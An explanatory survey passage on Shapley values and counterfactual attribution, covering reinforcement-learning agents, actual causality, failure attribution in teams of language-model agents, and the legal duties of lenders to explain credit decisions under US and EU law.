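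In Taxi, the agent has to pick up a passenger and take them to their destination. The features are the taxi's row and column, the passenger's location and the destination. Shi and colleagues look at two states:

| State and best action | Row | Column | Passenger | Destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger on board at the destination: drop off | −1.3 | −0.4 | −0.02 | +0.2 |
| Taxi at the waiting passenger: pick up | −0.9 | −0.4 | +0.16 | 0 |

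These values are averages over all the alternatives. The only positive values are for the destination when the taxi should drop the passenger off and for the passenger's location when it should pick them up. Shi and colleagues conclude that these features are crucial to the two decisions. They say the values for the taxi's position are negative because most of the alternatives are movements, which change that position.

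However, the values in the rows add up to about −1.5 and −1.1, and these totals shouldn't be negative. Shi and colleagues set the payoff of the empty coalition to zero, so each total should equal the best action's average advantage in expected return, which can't be below zero. The GridWorld values of −2.25 and +0.93 also have a negative total, −1.32. The agents may have learned inaccurate expected returns, or the calculation may differ from the one the paper describes. Either way, these tests are weak evidence about which features made the actions better.

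The method also explains why one action is better than another. That is the reason for the agent's choice only if the agent picks the action with the higher expected return, so Shi and colleagues limit the method to fully trained agents. To explain an agent's mistake, a developer would need to compare the action probabilities, as in the green squares example.

### How an action affects teammates

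The method of Selmonaj and colleagues credits agents for changing their teammates' choices, starting from the effects of single actions. All the agents choose their actions at the same time, but the method applies those actions one by one, in a random order. After each action, it checks how the policies have changed for the agents whose actions have not yet been applied.

One of its measures is how certain a waiting agent $j$ is about what to do:

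$$\log|A^j|-H(A^j),\qquad H(A^j)=-\sum_a \pi^j(a)\log\pi^j(a)$$

$|A^j|$ is the number of actions the agent can choose from, and $H$ is the entropy of its choice, which is highest when all actions are equally likely. In the earlier example of the lock, suppose the teammate is equally likely to go down or left at first, but has a 90% chance of going left once the lock is open. The entropy falls from 1 bit to about 0.47, so the agent that opened the lock gets credit for 0.53 bits. A second measure compares what two agents would do in each other's positions. Selmonaj and colleagues use the term "instrumental empowerment" for the influence that an agent could have on its teammates' future actions.

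In a foraging game, three agents have to surround the same apple and then load it together. In one state, an agent moves to the square below an apple. Its teammates become more certain about where to go, and every agent's estimated return rises.

Greater certainty isn't always good. In a game of tag, the prey's estimated return fell as predators came closer, but it became more certain about what to do, presumably because it had to flee. The measure also depends on states that may never have occurred. When agents move simultaneously, researchers have to construct the intermediate states, which no agent had a chance to react to.

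In simulated football, averaging can hide how other players affect a single decision. Selmonaj and colleagues tracked these effects on the player with the ball through one match. Just before a goal, teammates made that player more decisive about shooting, while opponents made the player less certain and lowered the estimated return. Averaged over 50 matches, neither group had a noticeable effect on the ball player's certainty or estimated return. This could mean that the ball player copes well with disturbances, as Selmonaj and colleagues suggest, or that positive and negative effects at different moments cancelled out. They acknowledge that averaging can make Shapley-based methods less accurate.

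### Whether the explanations help people

Beechey and Şimşek call formal user studies essential, but their own work doesn't include one. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) reports a user study with 50 participants on an agent that plays the video game Ms. Pac-Man. The method calculates Shapley values for the agent's decisions and trains a decision tree to imitate the agent. Participants saw the tree and four game states, and had to work out which action the tree would choose. The researchers recorded the participants' accuracy, response times and trust in the tree.

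The participants did not work from Shapley values, so the study can't show whether those values help people understand an agent. The tree's rules also test numbers produced by an image-processing network, for example whether feature 13 is at most 0.81. A person can follow such a rule correctly without knowing what it means in the game.

Understanding the tree may not mean understanding the agent either. In a test on a simulated lunar lander, Qian and colleagues trained a tree that chose the same action as one agent in 78% of states but earned only 46% of the agent's return. A simpler model matched the agent's action in only 73% of states but earned about twice the agent's return.

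Researchers could test SVERL directly by showing its values to one group of people but not to another, then asking both groups to predict what the agent will do in states they haven't seen.

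## Explaining one episode after it has happened

Speeding tends to cause crashes, but a particular speeding driver may have crashed because a tyre burst. SVERL's outcome values describe such tendencies, so the values for the Mastermind guess BA didn't depend on whether the guess was right. But once the game is over, we know the code and can ask what caused this result.

*From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (Baier, Funke and colleagues, 2021) calls this a backward question, because the outcome has already happened. People investigating a failure need answers to questions of this kind. Designers mostly need answers to forward questions, which ask how much power someone has over outcomes that are still open. The parliamentary power index measures that power.

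### Replaying an episode with one change

A backward answer needs a model of how the episode unfolded. A structural causal model writes each event as a function of earlier events and a noise term, which stands for chance. Given the functions and the noise terms, the whole episode follows. Judea Pearl's recipe for a counterfactual uses such a model in three steps:

1. Infer the chance events from the record of what happened.
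2. Change one action and leave the chance events as they were.
3. Work out the rest of the episode again.

Suppose a delivery robot needs 10 minutes by the short route and 15 by the long one, plus a traffic delay that averages zero (it can be negative). Today it took the long route and arrived after 18 minutes, so the delay was 3 minutes. If the delay would have been the same on the short route, the robot would have arrived after 13 minutes, rather than the 10 minutes of an average trip.

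A simulator generates chance events from a stream of random numbers, so nobody has to infer them. Two runs that start from the same state with the same random numbers, like those of Ruggeri and colleagues, have the same luck, so the difference between them is the effect of the changed action in that episode.

The runs can still differ in ways that aren't real effects of the changed action. If the action makes the program use one extra random number, every later event gets a number that went to a different event in the original run. Giving each source of chance its own stream of random numbers prevents this.

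Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, found that a replay can also go wrong because the environment behaves differently. They saved 24 states of a test environment in which software tools fail at random, then continued from the saved copies. A fixed program chose the actions, so any differences came from the environment. When tools failed 5% of the time, the restored runs differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states. When tools failed 20% of the time, they differed in 20 of the 24.

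The saved states left out the program's position in its random number sequence. Restoring that position as well removed every difference from the original run. Comparing restored copies with one another would not have revealed the problem, because five copies of the same state always agreed.

Language models are harder to replay. *Causal Agent Replay* notes that a hosted model's output can vary even at the setting meant to remove randomness, because rounding errors depend on how many requests the provider processes together. It is also hard to give two runs the same randomness once their conversations have diverged. The method therefore reruns the agent many times from the chosen step and reports how often each outcome occurs. This estimates the chance of a different outcome from that point on, averaged over the randomness in the reruns.

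### When chance has to be inferred

Outside a simulator, even perfect data may not settle what would have happened under a different decision. Suppose two treatments each cure half of all patients, and a patient who received the first was not cured. In one causal model, both treatments cure the same people, so the second would have failed too. In another, each treatment cures exactly the people the other doesn't, so the second would have worked. A trial that gives each patient one treatment can't distinguish the two models, because both predict a cure rate of 50% for each treatment.

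*Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) deals with this by using models with a property called counterfactual stability. There, changing the action can change the outcome only if it makes the new outcome more likely relative to the actual one. The second treatment doesn't make a cure more likely than the first, so in such a model this patient would still not have been cured. Counterfactual stability is a reasonable default, but the trial can't confirm it.

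In the sepsis study described earlier, Triantafyllou and colleagues rely on a similar assumption. They suggest that researchers who can't justify such an assumption could report a range instead, which for this patient would run from 0% to 100%.

### Actual causes and degrees of responsibility

Even when we know what would have happened otherwise, we need a rule for what counts as a cause. Lawyers use the but-for test, which asks whether the outcome would have changed without the action. As we saw earlier, no party passes this test when all three vote for a bill.

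Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition that handles such cases. As Baier and colleagues summarise it, an actual cause has to meet three conditions:

- The cause and the outcome both happened.
- The outcome depends on the cause, possibly only after we change certain other things or hold them fixed.
- No smaller part of the cause meets the first two conditions.

The definition has several versions, which differ in what the second condition allows. A standard example shows why that condition is necessary. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later, so Suzy's throw fails the but-for test. But if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle, the bottle would have survived without her throw, so her throw is a cause. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution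 in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) also uses this example.

Hana Chockler and Halpern turned this yes-or-no definition into a degree of responsibility:

$$\frac{1}{1+k}$$

Here $k$ is the smallest number of other changes needed before changing this one thing would alter the outcome. Those other changes must not alter the outcome by themselves. Something that isn't a cause has a degree of 0. *The Shapley Value in Database Management* (Bertossi, Livshits and colleagues, 2024) describes the degree as reflecting how much "company" a cause needs.

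When A and B vote yes and C votes no, the bill fails if either A or B switches. No other vote has to change first, so A and B each have a degree of 1. C's no vote didn't help the bill pass in any combination, so its degree is 0. If all three vote yes, a party's vote matters only after one other party switches. For example, if C switches to no, the bill still passes with 98 votes, but A's switch would then defeat it. So $k$ is 1, and each party has a degree of 1/2.

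These degrees aren't shares, and they add up to 2 in the first vote and 1.5 in the second.

### A Shapley game for one vote

The Shapley formula can divide responsibility for a single vote if the game is built from that vote. In this game, a coalition's members vote as they actually did, and all parties outside the coalition vote no. The payoff is 1 if the bill passes and 0 if it fails.

In the first vote, A and B both voted yes and C voted no. A coalition passes the bill only if it contains both A and B, so adding C never changes the result. Whichever of A and B joins second gets the credit, so A and B each have a value of 1/2 and C has a value of 0.

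| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A and B yes, C no** | | | |
| Degree of responsibility | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value for this vote | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| **All three yes** | | | |
| Degree of responsibility | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Shapley value for this vote | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

C's value of 1/3 in the power index therefore came from the choice of game, not from the Shapley formula.

The Shapley values still depend on how absent parties are assumed to vote. If they voted yes instead of no, every coalition would pass the bill, including the empty one, and all three values would be 0.

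Database researchers use a similar game to explain one answer to one query. In the version Bertossi and colleagues describe, the players are records in the database, and the payoff shows whether a given set of records is enough to produce the answer.

Shapley values can also fail to identify the actual cause even when the game uses the actions people actually took. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and only Suzy's hits it because hers arrives first. If the payoff is 1 when at least one person throws, Suzy and Billy each get 1/2. The payoff depends only on who threw, so no formula can recover from it which rock arrived first.

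### Attributing one change in a metric

Companies ask backward questions about numbers, such as why revenue fell yesterday. Sharma, Li and Jiao (2022), in *The Counterfactual-Shapley Value*, introduced the CF-Shapley value to explain one observed change in a metric. They compare the day in question with a reference day, such as the same weekday a week earlier. The score of input $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(Y_S(u)-Y_{S\cup\{i\}}(u)\bigr)$$

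$Y_S(u)$ is the value the metric would have had if the inputs in $S$ had been reset to their reference values. The chance events $u$ stay as they were on the day being explained. An earlier method, do-Shapley, averages over $u$ instead, so it describes an input's average effect.

Sharma and colleagues give an example of a system that crashes when its load reaches 0.9. Suppose three jobs add 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 to the load. None was running at the reference time, all three are running now, and the system has crashed. The largest job has a CF-Shapley value of 2/3 and the others have 1/6 each, because the largest could have caused the crash alone while the others could have caused it only together. All three have a degree of responsibility of 1/2, because stopping any one of them would prevent the crash only if another job were stopped too.

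The CF-Shapley value satisfies four axioms. Three are versions of efficiency, symmetry and null player that measure an input's contribution by resetting it. The fourth, approximation, requires the scores of any group of inputs to add up to roughly the change from resetting that group, in the same least-squares sense as Kernel SHAP.

The scores add up to the change that would result from resetting every input. This may differ from the observed change, because chance events also differed between the two days. The remainder is $Y_F(u)-Y_F(u')$, where $u'$ denotes the chance events on the reference day. A large remainder suggests that the analyst should choose a more similar reference day.

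Sharma and colleagues apply the method using Pearl's procedure. They fit a prediction model to each part of the system and treat each model's error on the day in question as that day's chance variation. They then reset some inputs, predict the metric again and add the same errors back.

The test used simulated data from a system that matches advertisements to web searches. The metric was the average number of ads matched per search, across ten categories of searches. Each simulation roughly doubled one input in two categories, chosen so that the first should have had the larger effect. The test then checked whether each method gave that category the highest score.

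CF-Shapley was right in nearly all simulations when the amount of advertising changed, and in 70–80% when the number of searches changed. Ordinary Shapley values and do-Shapley values were right in at most 50%. But CF-Shapley also modelled each category separately and combined them with the known formula, while the other two methods used a single, less accurate model of the overall metric. The test therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement came from holding that day's random variation fixed.

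Sharma and colleagues also applied the method to logs from a real system with about 250 categories. On December 4, 2021, the metric was about 1% higher than a week earlier. CF-Shapley attributed a rise of 6.5% to changes in advertising and a fall of 5.6% to changes in searches. More ads for internet and telecom services accounted for 4.5 points of the rise. The two large changes had nearly cancelled out, so they were not visible in the 1% total. Nobody knows the true attribution for a real system, so these figures are harder to check than the simulated ones.

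### When other agents would have reacted

If one agent had acted differently, the others might have too. Triantafyllou and colleagues (2022) show how this complicates the search for causes. In their example, a bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's water. An assassin sees this and poisons the wine instead, and the victim dies. Halpern's latest definition counts the bodyguard's choice as a cause, because the victim would have lived if the antidote had been in the wine and the assassin had still poisoned the wine. But the assassin would then have poisoned the water, so the victim would have died either way.

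Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a definition that accounts for what each agent knew. They start with a smallest set of changed actions that would have altered the outcome. An action in this set is part of the cause only if the agent would still have had the same information when choosing it. The other changes are conditions under which the cause matters. Under this definition, the assassin's choice is a cause and the bodyguard's is not.

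A related problem is that the degree of responsibility can be lower for a more determined agent. Suppose an assassin poisons the water at the first opportunity. If they would not have tried again, their degree is 1. If they would have used a second opportunity, preventing the death takes two changes, so their degree is 1/2. Triantafyllou and colleagues fix this by not letting extra changes to an agent's own actions lower that agent's responsibility. They also average over many possible causes instead of using only the one that gives the highest degree.

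The researchers tested the definitions on a card game in which two teams of two bid for prizes. One five-round game ended in a 0–0 draw, and they found 19 combinations of causes and conditions that explained why one team had not won. Across 250 games, correcting the older definitions for the problems described above changed the players' degrees of responsibility by up to 50–112% in total, depending on the method.

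The researchers knew every player's strategy and every chance event, and they checked every possible change. Triantafyllou and Radanovic later used a tree search to reduce the computation needed.

In the sepsis study, the separate effects of the clinician's and the AI's reactions didn't add up to their joint effect, with gaps of up to 95%, which Shapley values avoid. Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest that the clinician, when choosing at step 10, might have foreseen how the patient would respond but not how the AI would. Excluding the AI's share of the effect would give the clinician 73.5% of the blame.

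Shares like these depend on how the game treats indirect influence. In another test, a language model gave instructions to two robots. The researchers forced one robot to pick up a different object, so the model told it to deliver that object somewhere else. The model's Shapley value was zero because its instructions affected the result only through the robot's actions.

### Finding the mistake in a team of language models

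When a team of language models fails a task, a developer may have to read dozens of messages to find out why. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) call a mistake decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. If a run has several, they look for the earliest.

Their data set, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs from 127 teams. An algorithm designed 126 of the teams, whose runs have at most ten steps. The other team, Magentic-One, was built by hand, and its runs have up to 130 steps. Three experts spent about 84 hours identifying the decisive mistake in each run. They were unsure about 15–30% of their first answers, which they settled by discussion. Although the definition is counterfactual, they worked from the logs and did not rerun the teams with the mistakes corrected.

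Zhang and colleagues then asked GPT-4o to find the mistakes using three methods. It read the whole log at once, read one step at a time until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose the half of the log it judged to contain the mistake. Reading the whole log was best for identifying the agent that made the mistake, with 53.5% accuracy. Reading step by step was best for identifying the step where the mistake happened, but its accuracy was only 14.2%.

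All three methods were often wrong about individual runs, but they correctly identified which member of Magentic-One made decisive mistakes most often across its failed runs.

An explanation can also be wrong even when it names the right agent. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), GPT-4o named the right agent in about 60% of the Magentic-One runs but the right step in only 7%.

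Accuracy has risen since then, partly because the models are better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) simply asks recent models to find the mistake. Other work focuses the model on the relevant parts of the log. *FALAT* (2026) searches along the dependencies between steps, and *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) filters the log to likely candidates.

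*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) first uses a model to map which steps used information from which earlier steps. The model then marks suspicious steps, traces where each error came from and what it affected, and picks the decisive error. In one failed run, for example, an agent retrieved a correct table of films, a second agent left out one of the films, and a later step reported the wrong count. DeFA correctly attributed the failure to the second agent.

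| Method | Who&When runs | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, best result for each measure | All | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| *FALAT* | Algorithm-designed teams | 68.0% | 46.0% |
| *FALAT* | Magentic-One | 73.0% | 29.1% |
| Claude Opus 5, asked directly by Zheng and colleagues | Algorithm-designed teams | 66.7% | 50.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, asked directly by Zheng and colleagues | Magentic-One | 82.1% | 35.7% |
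| *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* | All | 72.3% | 50.0% |
| Deng and colleagues | All | 72.3% | 52.7% |

Small differences in this table mean little. The percentages for Claude Opus 5 are consistent with a test of only 28 Magentic-One runs, where a single run changes the score by 3.6 points. Even the best methods identify the wrong step in almost half of the runs.

A newer data set, Who&When Pro, has more certain answers because its creators inserted one mistake into each of thousands of successful runs. Deng and colleagues found the right step in 80.3% of 300 such runs. But a model that just read the whole log found it in about 70%, compared with 18% on Who&When. Inserted mistakes therefore seem much easier to find than natural ones.

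Some explanations that differ from the experts' may still be valid. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that one failure can have several valid explanations, and that earlier tests made models look worse by accepting only one.

### Testing a diagnosis by rerunning the failure

Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that a reader can't tell from a log whether something caused a failure or merely happened in the same run. They want researchers to restore the run to an earlier point, change only the cause given in the explanation, and let the agent continue.

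Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, use this approach to score diagnoses without expert labels. Their agents handle refunds, stock and recalls for a simulated online shop. A second model reads a failed run and proposes one replacement action $a'$ at one step $t$. The original agent then continues from there five times. To allow for recoveries that would have happened anyway, the researchers also rerun the agent five times with its original action $a_t$. The score is the difference in success rates:

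$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5}Y_j(t,a')-\frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5}Y_j(t,a_t)$$

$Y_j$ is 1 if the agent succeeds and 0 if it fails. The environment is deterministic, so only the agent's choices vary.

Grok 4.7, the best of 13 models tested on 62 failures, raised the success rate by 51.3 points. The ranking of the models is uncertain because no difference between any two was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Five of the failures could not be repaired by any model.

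A successful repair doesn't always identify the original cause, because a late action may undo the damage from an early mistake. Canale and Soulis acknowledge that their score measures whether a change works, not whether it corrects the earliest error. This difference could matter to a developer who wants to prevent the next failure.

Changing one action also can't divide credit between mistakes that together caused a failure. *Causal Agent Replay* divides it with Shapley values, treating the steps of one run as the players. Steps in a coalition keep their actual actions, the agent chooses again at the other steps, and the payoff is the probability of failure.

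Suppose a run fails only if two steps both go wrong, and each independently goes wrong 30% of the time. Both went wrong in this run. The probability of failure is 9% if the agent redoes both steps, 30% if it redoes only one, and 100% if it redoes neither. Keeping a step's original action therefore adds 21 percentage points if that step is kept first and 70 if it is kept second, which average to a Shapley value of 45.5 points. The two values add up to the full difference of 91 points. Redoing one step at a time while keeping the other would give each step 70 points, or 140 in total.

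In such a case, the method estimated 44 and 45 points for two of the steps and almost nothing for a third, irrelevant one. However, the paper validates the method only on two artificial examples with known answers, and it doesn't cover tools with real side effects, such as issuing a refund.

*Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) combines Shapley values with a causal model, learned from data, of how the agents affect one another. *CausalLoss-Fin* (2026) separates the losses caused by a financial agent's decisions from those caused by faults in the infrastructure that supplies its information, then uses Shapley values to divide the infrastructure losses among individual messages. For these losses, the agent may have made a sensible decision with the information it had, and the method attributes the loss to a message that arrived late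 or not at all.

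## Use in decisions about individual people

A rejected loan applicant usually can't rerun the bank's model to test an explanation, as developers can with a failed agent, and has only the reasons the bank gives. Lenders can use SHAP values to select those reasons, but the choices made in computing the values affect which reasons the applicant is given and whether they are legally adequate.

### From a score to a stated reason

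A lender can turn a model's output into written reasons in five steps:

1. Choose the output to explain, such as a credit score or an estimated chance of default.
2. Choose a reference group.
3. Compute a SHAP value for each feature.
4. Rank the features that counted against the applicant.
5. Translate the top few into standard phrases, such as "length of credit history".

Suppose a lender adds up points for four factors, including debt, and approves anyone with at least 200. Heavier debt earns fewer points. One applicant scores 180. The lender could compare her with everyone who applied or only with people who narrowly passed.

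| Factor | Her points | Average, all applicants | Average, narrowly approved | SHAP value against all | SHAP value against narrowly approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 50 | 52 | 58 | −2 | −8 |
| Debt | 40 | 62 | 50 | **−22** | −10 |
| Length of credit history | 30 | 36 | 52 | −6 | **−22** |
| Income | 60 | 40 | 42 | +20 | +18 |
| **Total** | 180 | 190 | 202 | −10 | −22 |

Because the model is additive, each SHAP value is the applicant's points for a feature minus the comparison group's average for that feature. Debt is the main reason she scored below the average applicant, but the length of her credit history is the main reason she scored below people who only just got a loan.

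Many SHAP analyses use the training data as the reference group, which may amount to a third comparison. Lenders usually train default models on the loans they made, because nobody knows whether the applicants they refused would have repaid. The explanation then compares an applicant with the average borrower, not the average applicant. If borrowers in this example averaged 66 points for debt and 53 for credit history, her SHAP values for the two would be nearly equal, at −26 and −23.

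The ranking also depends on how the lender groups its data. Credit history might consist of three columns, such as the age of the oldest account, the average age of all accounts and the time since the newest one. If their SHAP values against the narrowly approved group were −8, −7 and −7, debt would rank first at −10. Adding the three values together would put credit history first again at −22. For this scorecard, that sum equals the value the columns would get as a single player, but in a model with interactions the two can differ.

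Translating Shapley values into stated reasons can introduce errors even when the ranking is right. ABA Banking Journal's *Compliance question of the month* (2026) discusses a mortgage applicant who had enough income, but whose bank couldn't determine whether it would continue. "Insufficient income" would be an inaccurate reason, and the article suggests wording about the continuation or stability of income instead. A lender that automatically translates every negative value for an income-related column as "insufficient income" would make this mistake.

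### What US lenders must disclose

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to give specific, principal reasons for refusing credit, or to tell applicants that they can ask for them. Saying that an applicant's score was too low isn't enough.

Regulation B leaves the method of choosing reasons to the lender. The official commentary from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), *Comment for 1002.9*, accepts two methods for credit scoring systems. A lender may pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below either the average for all applicants or the average for those at or slightly above the passing score. For an additive scorecard, these methods produce the two SHAP rankings in the table.

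The commentary doesn't mention SHAP, but it also accepts any other method whose results are substantially similar to either of these. A model with interactions has no separate score for each factor, so it is unclear what a lender would compare its SHAP ranking with to show this similarity. The two accepted methods can also disagree, as they do here, so similarity to one of them is a loose test.

In this example, the lender could list all three negative factors. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help, so if a model uses 30 factors, the ranking determines which ones the lender leaves out.

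The value function also matters legally, because the reasons a lender gives must relate only to factors that the system scored. A lender using conditional Shapley values could name a column that the model never uses. Marginal values avoid that error but, as in the switch example, could still lead the lender to name a factor that made no difference to the decision about this applicant.

Some refusals come from an automatic rule or an employee's review rather than the score. If a lender automatically refuses anyone who has declared bankruptcy, it must give bankruptcy as the reason, whatever a SHAP analysis of the score would show. If an applicant passes the scoring stage and an employee then turns her down, the lender must give reasons from the employee's review.

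The reasons a lender must give can be brief. According to the CFPB, a lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against someone, so "length of residence" is an acceptable reason. Our applicant might learn that debt was a reason without learning how much she would have to repay, or whether repaying it would get her approved.

The CFPB used to offer more guidance on complex models. According to the law firm Krieg DeVault, a 2022 circular said lenders couldn't excuse a failure to give reasons by claiming their technology was too complicated or opaque to understand. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) added that lenders using AI couldn't rely on the reasons in the CFPB's sample forms if those reasons weren't accurate and specific.

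The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, according to its list of *Withdrawn Guidance*. They were among 67 documents covered by *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), which explains that the bureau now wants to issue guidance only where it is necessary and reduces the burden of compliance. The notice contains no specific objection to either circular and describes the withdrawals as "not necessarily final".

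Regulation B and its commentary still require accurate reasons, with or without the circulars. The CFPB amended the regulation in April 2026, but the three changes described in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* don't alter the duty to give reasons. They concern discrimination claims, discouraging people from applying, and special-purpose credit programs.

Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, reports that from January 1, 2027, banks in Colorado must show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan or an account, and give them a way to correct mistakes. A list of the top four SHAP values wouldn't meet this requirement, because it would leave out a wrong entry in someone's file if that entry ranked fifth.

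### What EU law requires

In the main European case, a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, known as CK, a contract worth 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet had rated her credit as too poor. She asked how the firm had reached that result. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

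In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in case C-203/22 that the firm must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" in a way that lets the person understand which of her data it used and how. According to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), providing the algorithm or a list of every computational step isn't enough, but the court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have changed the result.

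A firm can't refuse to explain a decision simply by claiming a trade secret. According to CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, the firm can give the protected information to an authority or court, which then weighs the firm's interests against the customer's.

Because the scorecard above is additive, its SHAP values show how different data would have changed the result. If the applicant had the average applicant's debt, she would gain 22 points, two more than she needs. If the model had interactions, the lender would have to run it on changed data or search for a counterfactual, as described earlier.

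Since November 20, 2026, EU consumers have had a further right when a credit assessment involves automated processing of their personal data. Under Article 18(8) of the revised Consumer Credit Directive, as described by SmarterArticles, they can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing. They can also ask for human involvement and a review of the decision. The GDPR right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing.

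Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* gives people a right to an explanation from the organisation that used a high-risk AI system to make a decision about them. The right applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use, with an exception for fraud detection.

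It is less clear when this right takes effect. The original date was August 2, 2026. Shortly before then, an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the obligations for high-risk uses such as credit scoring to December 2, 2027 (*Digital Omnibus on AI*). *Digital Omnibus AI*, by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, identifies the postponed rules as Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III.

Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and a timeline from the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF, 2026) shows that the Omnibus kept the general starting date for provisions without their own dates. On that reading, the right already applies. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are in Section 1 of Chapter III. A lender could argue that no credit model legally counts as high-risk until December 2027, so nobody can use the right against the lender before then.

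A Shapley ranking could help a lender meet each of these duties, but none of them completely:

| Duty | What a ranking could provide | What else the lender would need |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation B | The factors that lowered the score most | Accurate wording, and any reasons from outside the score |
| GDPR, after C-203/22 | Which data moved the score, compared with a stated group | A plain account of how the system used the data |
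| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Part of the explanation of the assessment | The risks of the processing, and a human review on request |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Candidates for the main elements of the decision | The part the score played in the procedure, such as whether staff could overrule it |

Researchers dispute whether technical explanations of this kind satisfy European law. SmarterArticles reports that a systematic review by Benjamin Fresz, Elena Dubovitskaya and Marco Huber found that most research meant to connect the law with explanation methods fails to do so. A legal scholar in Poland calls technical explanations a "regulatory fiction". Three researchers in Germany argue that the most popular methods can't show people whether the decision about them was wrong.

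A SHAP value does not show whether the data behind it are accurate. If a bank's file wrongly records a missed payment, the SHAP value for missed payments is the same as it would be if the record were true. But an applicant who sees "missed payments" listed in an explanation of her score can check her file and dispute the entry. She would find it harder to challenge the weight the model gives to a correct entry, because a SHAP value shows only how much the entry moved the score, not whether it should have.

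### Whether the explanations help people judge cases

Loan officers and doctors also see SHAP values when they decide whether to follow a model's advice. We can't tell from the Shapley axioms whether this improves their decisions, because the axioms only concern how the values divide up a payoff.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* sorts tests of explanations into three kinds. The most common kind involves no people. For example, researchers remove the top-ranked features and measure how much the model's output changes. In the second kind, non-experts do a simplified task. In the third, experts do their actual work with the explanations, which is often the most relevant evidence for real decisions. The survey describes these expert tests as rare, expensive and low in statistical power, meaning that they can easily miss a real effect. Its literature search ended in April 2025, so this assessment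 doesn't cover later trials with clinicians or other experts.

A trial that tests whether SHAP values help doctors needs a comparison group that sees the prediction without them. If doctors who see a prediction with SHAP values do better than doctors who see neither, the prediction alone may have helped them.

Studies of SHAP explanations also need to measure doctors' accuracy separately from their trust in the model. Suppose a model gives yes-or-no advice on 100 cases and is right in 80. Doctors who see only the advice follow it in 60 of the 80 cases where it is right and 10 of the 20 where it is wrong. With SHAP values added, they follow it in 70 of the 80 and all 20 of the cases where it is wrong. They now follow the advice in 90 cases instead of 70, but they still make the right decision in only 70.

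| | Advice only | Advice with SHAP values |
|---|---|---|
| Followed correct advice | 60 of 80 | 70 of 80 |
| Followed wrong advice | 10 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Followed advice overall | 70% | 90% |
| Correct decisions | 70% | 70% |

The doctors in this invented example rely on the model much more, but their decisions are no better. The explanations would look successful in a study that measured only trust or acceptance.

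Asking experts whether an explanation looks sensible has a similar weakness. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* distinguishes plausibility (agreement with human judgement) from faithfulness (agreement with what the model does). An explanation can highlight the evidence a doctor would use while the model relies on something else. An explanation can also be faithful without being plausible. On ERASER, a set of language tasks in which people marked the words that justified each answer, attribution methods that scored well on automatic tests often failed to pick out those words.

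Researchers can test an attribution method against a known right answer by planting a shortcut. In a test for text classifiers that the survey describes, they add a telltale word to the training data, confirm that the model has learned to use it, and check whether the method ranks the word near the top. A user study could also check whether people who see the attributions notice the shortcut and stop trusting the model in the cases it affects.

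### What to report with an attribution

Insurance regulators also have to judge explanations of models, including models that set the price of a policy. In February 2026, Raymond Sheh, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, presented *Shapley Values and the Reason for Explanation* to a book club of the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the organisation of US state insurance regulators. Sheh, who was speaking in a personal capacity, advised regulators to start with what they need an explanation for and then ask whether SHAP can provide it.

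Sheh classifies a SHAP explanation as a "post-hoc rationalization". The explanation is consistent with the model's behaviour but is not meant to show how the model reached its output. It is valid for one case only and doesn't show what a small change would do.

Computing marginal Shapley values can create impossible inputs. In the presentation's example, SHAP may explain a prediction about a one-year-old by filling in the child's height from an adult's record, which produces a baby who is six feet tall.

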